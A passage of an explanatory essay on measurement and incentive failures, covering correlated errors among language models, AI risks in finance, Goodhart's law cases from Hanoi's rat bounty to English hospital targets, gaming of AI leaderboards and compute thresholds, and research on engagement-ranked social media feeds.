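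*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between models' forecasting errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9*r*) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 and ten different models to about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among three leading companies' models, but the models had probably seen the answers to some of its questions in training, which would make them look more alike.

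Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. They had models rank real CVs, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its list. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job. The simulation also let firms compete for staff. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model and the best when they used the newest models, even though the newest models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the firms wanted the same people, who could then choose between them. Greater similarity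 can therefore hurt some people and help others, and a more accurate model may be worth the loss of variety.

### AI in finance so far

Researchers have measured errors in tests and simulations, but nobody has shown that shared AI models have caused a financial crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how they might. Many banks could misjudge the same borrowers because their models share a flaw, or trading systems could take similar positions and sell together during a market panic. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for an investment fund run by AI agents, warns that a shared language model could turn 21 apparently different investment methods into "a single hidden bet". This warning is a conjecture, and the design reduces the danger by having the agents use conventional methods that do not depend on the language model.

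In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank has begun to use simulations to test for herding by AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its more immediate worries are a possible bubble in share prices, cyber attacks and the opaque debts of AI companies, all of which its July assessment stressed, according to *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026). A bubble could do great damage even if no bank used AI.

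In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, advised authorities on which AI risks to track, including how far financial firms depend on a few AI suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board also said that monitoring of these risks was at an early stage and that correlations between markets were especially hard to track.

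The FSB has since settled on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) describes the draft, which covers how a firm governs its AI, manages risks as it develops and uses the systems, and deals with cyber attacks and outside suppliers. A bank could follow such advice carefully and still choose the same model as its competitors. To find this out, a regulator would need to know which models all the banks use and compare their mistakes.

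## Targets and bounties that backfired

Governments often try to steer people by rewarding or penalizing something they can count. Capital rules for banks are one example. Sometimes the result is absurd, as when a colonial government paid for dead rats and people began to breed them. But other targets have done a lot of good despite widespread cheating, so we should ask why some targets work and others backfire.

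### What happens to a measure under pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. In the 1980s, British ministers set targets for the money supply because its growth had usually been followed by inflation. People and banks then moved money between kinds of account, partly because of new banking rules, and the total was no longer a good predictor of inflation.

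The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in 1976. The more that decisions depend on a social indicator, he wrote, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which are useful under ordinary teaching but lose their value when scores become the goal. Campbell shared Goodhart's concern about losing information, but he also worried about harm to the schools.

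A school under pressure to raise its test scores can do so in several ways. Staff can correct pupils' answers after the test. They can neglect subjects that are not tested, such as music. They can also drill pupils in the kinds of questions the test contains. Drilling is not cheating, but it makes a high score mostly a sign of practice, when it used to be a fair sign that a child read well. It matters which of these is happening, because an audit can catch altered answer sheets but will not restore teaching time to neglected subjects.

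### Rats' tails in Hanoi

In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi feared bubonic plague, which spreads through the fleas on rats. They had built modern sewers under the European quarter, and rats had moved in. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed what followed in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). The city first paid Vietnamese workers to hunt rats in the sewers. They killed thousands a day, and more than 20,000 on one day in June, but this made little difference.

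Officials then offered the public one cent for each rat's tail, which spared the city from disposing of the bodies. People soon noticed live rats without tails. The catchers had cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed. Others smuggled rats in from the countryside, and inspectors found people farming them on the edge of the city. The government cancelled the bounty.

People in Hanoi who cut off a rat's tail and released the rat falsified the count of rats killed. Those who farmed rats also made the supply of rats depend on the bounty. Nobody knows how many rats they bred, so the episode does not prove that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

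A similar story about cobras in Delhi is better known but has much weaker support. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after it in 2001. Supposedly the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money, then released them when the payments stopped. The story is possible, since British officials did pay for dead snakes in nineteenth-century India, but nobody seems to have produced any record of the breeding or the release from that time.

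### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows were eating their grain, and he put the birds on a list of four pests to eradicate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Biologists objected. Sparrows feed their chicks largely on insects, which make up as much as 70% to 80% of a fledgling's diet. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import more birds.

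Mao went ahead in 1958. Millions of people smashed nests and banged pots to keep the sparrows from landing until they dropped dead from exhaustion. By common estimates, people killed about two billion sparrows in two years, so the campaign met its target. Insects then spread widely, and scientists protested again. In March 1960, Mao replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. By then China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961.

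Historians had long suspected a connection, and Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Campaigning for Extinction*. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they estimated how well each county suited the birds from modern sightings and conditions such as temperature, rainfall and soil. They took harvest figures for 610 rural counties from local histories that scholars compiled decades later. These figures are more reliable than the official statistics of the time. If sparrows had been protecting crops, harvests should have fallen most after 1958 in the counties that suited the birds best.

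Harvests in 1958–61 fell more in counties that were more suitable for sparrows. For each standard deviation of suitability (roughly the typical gap between a county's score and the average), rice harvests fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat harvests by an extra 8.7%. Suitable counties had not been falling behind before the campaign. Their sweet potato harvests increased, possibly because sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, though the government had also begun to let farmers plant them for their own use.

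The state's demand for grain made the lost harvests so deadly. Officials expected the campaign to increase grain production, and they raised quotas in the counties where harvests were falling most. Local officials also inflated their harvest figures to please their superiors, which misled the planners further. In 1960, each standard deviation increase in a county's suitability for sparrows was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, compared with an average death rate of 33.9 per 1,000. Frank and colleagues calculate that the loss of the sparrows accounts for about a fifth of the missing crops and nearly two million deaths, or between 4% and 12% of the famine's toll, depending on which estimate of the toll is right.

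The estimate for crops is stronger than the one for deaths. Frank and colleagues' main estimate of the effect on deaths, averaged over 1958 to 1961, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although a simpler comparison of counties more and less suitable for sparrows does show an increase. Nobody kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the role of insects is inferred. Other policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of forced industrial and farm expansion, may have hit the same counties hardest, though the crop results held up when the researchers allowed for several of them. It is reasonable to believe that killing the sparrows made the famine worse, but the figure of two million deaths is rough.

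### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 1997 some patients in England were waiting more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each health service organisation, or trust, based heavily on a few targets. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They found large improvements in the reported figures, but also a good deal of gaming.

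| Target | Reported improvement | Documented gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave the department within four hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances, or cancelled operations during the weeks that counted |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts "corrected" their times |
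| No long waits for planned admission | Almost nobody waited over 12 months by March 2003 | Nine trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

Some ambulance trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls come from a town and 20 from villages, and crews reach 70% of the town calls and half of the village calls in time. The trust reaches 66 calls out of 100 in time and misses its target. If it moves every ambulance into town, it might reach 95% of the town calls in time and none of the village calls. That raises the total to 76, which meets the target, but villagers who have heart attacks are more likely to die.

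The worst documented harm came from neglecting care that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Patients' reports also cast doubt on the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were out within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they were. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody was systematically checking the data.

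Economists have since found that targets backed by penalties did shorten hospital waits in England. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no comparable penalties. Relative to Scotland, the number of people waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the number waiting more than a year by about 60%. However, health spending may have grown faster in England, and the size of the gap depends on which waiting lists one counts. The comparison also could not reveal harm elsewhere in the hospital. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, looked for such harm and found that hospitals had cut waits without diverting effort from other work or leaving patients in worse health.

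Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour target in emergency departments. An unusual number of patients leave just before four hours, a spike that Bevan and Hood had listed among the signs of gaming. Gruber and colleagues used the spike to estimate how long these patients would have stayed without the target. They found that the target shortened the stays of the patients it affected by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14%. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, perhaps sometimes only to meet the target, but the extra admissions did not seem to explain the fall in deaths. The result depends on an accurate estimate of what would have happened without the target, but it seriously challenges the view that the spike is only evidence of cheating.

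Averages can hide differences between hospitals. Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso found that some hospitals responded to waiting-time targets by treating everyone faster, while others delayed patients with short waits so that they could treat those with long ones. At Stafford Hospital, where many patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009, a public inquiry under Robert Francis blamed managers partly for putting targets and finances ahead of care. The targets probably did more good than harm overall, but the harm included people going blind.

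Hospital targets worked better than the rat bounty largely because a shorter wait is worth having in itself, while a rat's tail is useful only as proof of a dead rat. A hospital manager who wanted to keep her job could falsify the records, but she could also hire more staff, which helped patients.

### Is "it will backfire" a good argument?

The economist Albert Hirschman distrusted how readily people predict that reforms will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he described three stock arguments that opponents of reform had used for two centuries. The first, "perversity", is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, as when critics said that relief for the poor would create more poverty. The second, "futility", is that it will change nothing, and the third, "jeopardy", is that it will endanger something people already have. The perversity argument is convenient because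 a critic can claim to share the reformer's goal while opposing every attempt to reach it.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but thought they were rarer than the argument implies, since side effects are often welcome and harmful ones usually cancel only part of the gain. He also criticised reformers for stock arguments of their own. But his book doesn't show that any particular warning is wrong. Zhu Xi, for example, correctly predicted that killing sparrows would backfire.

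Car safety is a better test, because economists have argued over it for fifty years. From the late 1960s the United States required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection in new cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman compared later road deaths with a projection from earlier trends and concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died. In Hirschman's terms this is mainly a futility argument, though for pedestrians it is a perversity argument.

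Peltzman's mechanism is plausible. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit later found that American racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, although people who race for prizes may respond more than commuters. Peltzman's conclusion about the size of the effect has held up badly. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that made seat belts compulsory at different times, and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, with no significant sign of more careless driving. The reduction was smaller than the government's safety agency had claimed. Someone who says that a rule will backfire needs to estimate how large the reaction will be, not just show that there will be one.

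### Rankings of AI models

AI developers compete for places in public rankings, which help them win customers and investors. One of the most influential has been Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but the team published supporting data. For instance, they entered two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

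Picking the best of many scores exploits this sort of luck. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level. The ranking's operators replied that votes keep arriving after a model's release and soon correct a lucky score. That is a good answer if the versions are equally good, but it helps less if the company has picked the version whose style voters like best, because new votes will favour that style too.

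Something like this happened with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised second place for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, but released a different model, which later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. Votes measure which answer people prefer on a quick reading, which may not be the more useful one, just as engagement is an imperfect measure of what social media users value.

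### Legal thresholds for AI

Lawmakers regulating AI have also had to choose something to count. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue over $500 million.

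Developers are likely to stay just below such lines. Many French labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, and Luis Garicano and colleagues found unusually many firms with 49. But there seems to be no documented case of an AI developer limiting a model's training, or its own revenue, to escape these duties. Such a case would be hard to spot, since leading companies seldom publish how much computing power they use.

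In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that complied with the rule because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It was otherwise much the same as the A100. A year later the government dropped the data-speed test and relied on measures of computing performance, which covered the A800.

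A threshold can also become a poor measure of capability without anyone trying to avoid it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet in the company's own tests, V3 came close to the best models of the time. DeepSeek had good reason to save computing power regardless of European law. The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, but this helps only if officials learn what the model can do.

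### Targets that are harder to game

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them less predictable. People could know the general standard without knowing exactly what inspectors would measure or when, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They also proposed independent checks of the data and more in-person visits, because staff often tell inspectors about things that never reach the statistics. For AI, the equivalents would be test questions developers have not seen and a rule that every score counts, even the bad ones.

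How a reward is calculated also matters. A single cut-off, such as eight minutes, gives no credit for reaching a patient in nine minutes instead of twenty, but a payment that rises gradually as response times fall would. Basing each year's target on last year's result penalizes managers who do well by giving them a harder target, which is why Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5% and never by 25%.

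Adding measures only partly prevents people from neglecting the work that a target leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an important part of a job is hard to measure, strong rewards for the rest will draw effort away from it. Paying a flat salary can then be better. The same reasoning suggests keeping penalties light where a target covers only a small part of what matters.

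Independent checking has the best experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

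## Engagement ranking on social media

A social media feed is the list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, X or TikTok. Twitter, now X, used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most platforms now use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. Critics blame it for making politics angrier and teenagers unhappier. Companies probably wanted neither result, but Facebook was slow to respond when its own staff told it about some of the harm.

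### How ranking works

For each post it might show, the software estimates the chance that the user will take each of several actions. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

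The weights matter a great deal. Under a scheme that Facebook adopted in 2018, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Suppose a user might see these two posts:

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's baby | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Angry post about immigration | 5% | 6% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.55 |

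If every action counted the same, the baby post would score 0.25 and the angry post 0.15. With Facebook's weights, the angry post scores more than twice as high as the baby post. Twitter's published code from 2023 similarly gave the predicted chance of a reply 27 times as much weight as the predicted chance of a like.

Companies adjust the weights by experiment. They change a weight for a random sample of users, compare how much those users and everyone else use the app, and usually keep the change if use goes up. If people come back to read replies, and they reply most to posts that annoy them, the experiments will favour annoying posts without any engineer deciding to promote anger.

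### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and relatives. People would see fewer news articles and viral videos. He said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result but to benefit more from that time.

Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 showed a second motive. Users had been commenting and sharing less during 2017, and staff feared that they would eventually stop visiting. More conversation would help with both this decline and the problem Facebook had cited publicly, so the public explanation may have been sincere even though it also suited the company.

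But Facebook gave a long comment the same points whether it was part of a quarrel or a friendly chat. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Facebook's data scientists wrote in internal memos that the change had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

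According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook researchers confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Staff proposed several remedies. In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health that were likely to be reshared in long chains. According to a memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce interactions. That September the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and violent content and were as active as before.

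Facebook replied that the documents gave a misleading picture, and that Americans had been growing more divided since long before the company existed. A critic of the company did choose which documents to copy, but Facebook's employees had written them at the time, for one another.

### Can a company know and still not intend?

Facebook did not intend the anger in either 2018 or 2020, since it wanted comments and would presumably have been happy to get them from pleasant posts. But by 2020 it knew about the anger, as a steelworks owner knows about the soot the works produces.

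The company could still choose whether to continue, and its reasons for continuing varied. Dropping the points for angry reactions did not reduce activity, so the delay looks more like caution or inertia than greed. With reshares, the memo suggests that Zuckerberg weighed a known harm against a loss of interactions and gave the interactions priority. De Zwart did not want the word "unintended" to hide this kind of trade-off. The harm may have been unintended, but that is a poor excuse once somebody has described the trade-off in a memo. The law often reaches the same conclusion, because negligence requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care.

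### Experiments on feeds

We cannot tell from Facebook's memos whether ranking made users angrier or whether angry people followed angry accounts. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked, and they also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order.

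The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. For political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's picks. They liked its choices very slightly better overall, but its political choices less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent is a poor guide to what people want to see.

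Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see more like them. This made the feed less angry, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the study could not show whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents.

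Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied whether feed ranking affects lasting attitudes. Working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, they switched randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

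In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to its feed during this experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The original researchers had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook dropped by about 24% in that period. If the emergency changes caused all of that drop and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

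The original team had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. But according to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that the researchers had not widely discussed Facebook's changes, although the company had announced them publicly. The criticism mainly affects the finding about misinformation. It could also help explain why attitudes did not change, since switching to a chronological feed would make less difference if Facebook's changes had already improved the usual one.

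Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, altered X's feed without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After three days with the feeds unchanged, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

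People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say that this equals about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party, which sounds like a lot mainly because that change is slow. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees. Most participants did not notice any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers hoped for. Changing which posts they saw did not measurably reduce how much they used X.

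### Turning the algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off, whereas earlier research had mostly tested switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

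Among the quarter who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other party.

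This asymmetry probably arises because people keep following the accounts they discover. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations. New users of the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could see, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. This comparison is not conclusive, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. The political direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might push people the other way or not at all.

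### Why the results need not conflict

These experiments measured different outcomes, so no single one can settle whether algorithms polarise people. Piccardi and colleagues found that their changes affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not the emotions they reported after the week ended. Opinions about a current news story may also shift more easily than loyalty to a party, which many people have held for decades.

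The treatments also differed. Moving hostile posts down the feed removes one suspected cause, while a chronological feed changes almost everything at once and may bring in other bad content. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that the participants in the study by Guess and colleagues had already used the algorithm for years, which is a good reason why that study might have found no effect even if the algorithm had influenced people.

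The experiments also have a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. Each team changed what some individuals saw while everyone else's feed stayed the same. A party that had learned to write negative posts for Facebook's algorithm had no reason to stop when several thousand Americans were switched to a chronological feed, and those people would still see what such parties wrote. To find out whether ranking has made public debate nastier, researchers would need to change it for a whole network or a whole country. Without such a test, a finding of "no effect" on individuals is weak evidence that ranking has had no effect on politics, and it isn't evidence of a large effect either.

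### Staying because everyone else does

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found a problem with treating people's continued use of a platform as evidence that they benefit from it. Economists usually reason this way because people who dislike what a platform does to them can leave. In 2023 the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. They first asked how much each user would need to be paid to deactivate alone. Then they asked how much each would need if other participating students at the same college were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students, including themselves, deactivate.

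| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| To leave when others are leaving | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| To have everyone leave, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The averages imply that a typical TikTok user is $24 worse off because the app exists, and would be another $55 worse off as the only person without it, for a total loss of about $79. Like a firm on the lake, the user would be worse off stopping alone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. When The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) includes students who do not use TikTok, the average amount they would pay rises to $43, which makes sense if non-users are the ones who feel excluded.

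Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. People wanted to keep the map apps even when everyone would lose them. A more serious weakness is that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are willing to leave may like the platforms less than others do. Participants also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, and in the Instagram survey they put the chance at about 45%. However, those who thought it more likely were even keener on it, so these doubts probably made the estimates of support for it too low.

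The trap weakens a common defence of ranking, that users would leave if it harmed them. But the trap does not depend on ranking, since a chronological TikTok could also leave people out.

### Division without an engagement algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether platforms would have the same problems without ranking. They simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users could write posts about the news, repost other users' posts and follow each other.

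The users soon divided by party. About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, much as mild preferences sorted the stars and zeros in Schelling's segregation model into clusters. A tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was weak.

Larooij and Törnberg say that this happened without recommendation algorithms, which is a bit too strong. Half of each user's feed consisted of posts by strangers, and the software favoured posts that other users had often reposted, which is a crude form of engagement ranking. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. The most popular account in that version had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but users were about as divided by party as before, and the link between partisanship and popularity was stronger.

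None of the other five remedies tested solved the problem either. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced division the most. It raised the share of links between the parties from about 8% to 13%, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing people more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because people kept reposting their own side.

The simulation makes it plausible that chronological feeds would disappoint their supporters, but real people may behave differently from the simulated users. A language model trained on millions of complaints about American partisans may produce caricatures of them, and it is disputed whether such models can stand in for people at all. The simulated users also could not get bored and log off.

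### Are young people worse off?

Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health is even less settled. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s. Critics such as Candice Odgers reply that the correlations are small, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media rather than become unhappy because of it. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' well-being. Haidt objects that this figure combines all kinds of screen use, and that the links are stronger for girls who use social media heavily. A University of Manchester study that followed about 25,000 pupils over three school years found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

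The best evidence of harm concerns young adults. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. The effect was roughly a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job. Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that time, so engagement ranking cannot explain the decline. The researchers thought that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

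Experiments in which people quit social media show smaller effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.04 in the Instagram group. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, these results may understate what would happen if everybody quit, because the participants' friends were still online. Having friends still online might affect a 14-year-old more than an adult, but nobody has run the experiment on whole schools for long enough to know.

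### Verdicts and age limits

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young people have sued over how companies design the apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles jury considered one woman's case, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager. But internal documents were important in both trials, and it will now be more expensive for a company to ignore its own researchers' warnings about a harm.

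Some lawmakers have regulated ranking itself. A California law from 2024 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The results from X suggest that this option may do little for people who have spent years following what the algorithm showed them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations, broke EU law.

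Australia went furthest. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused. By March the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had reported that many children still had accounts and was investigating several of the largest platforms.

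The regulator has also commissioned a study with Stanford University that will follow young people and their families for at least two years. Early counts of closed accounts cannot show whether children sleep better or feel less anxious. The collective trap is probably the best argument for an age limit, because a rule for everyone spares a child from being the only one who leaves. But if most of a class finds a way round the rule, the few who obey it will be left out.

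## Pricing software that keeps prices high without an agreement

Sellers increasingly leave their prices to software. Le Chen and colleagues studied more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015 and found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. The more advanced programs try different prices and favor those that earn more, much as a social media company adjusts its feed. When competing sellers all use such programs, prices may stay high even though the sellers have made no agreement.

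### Why nobody cuts the price

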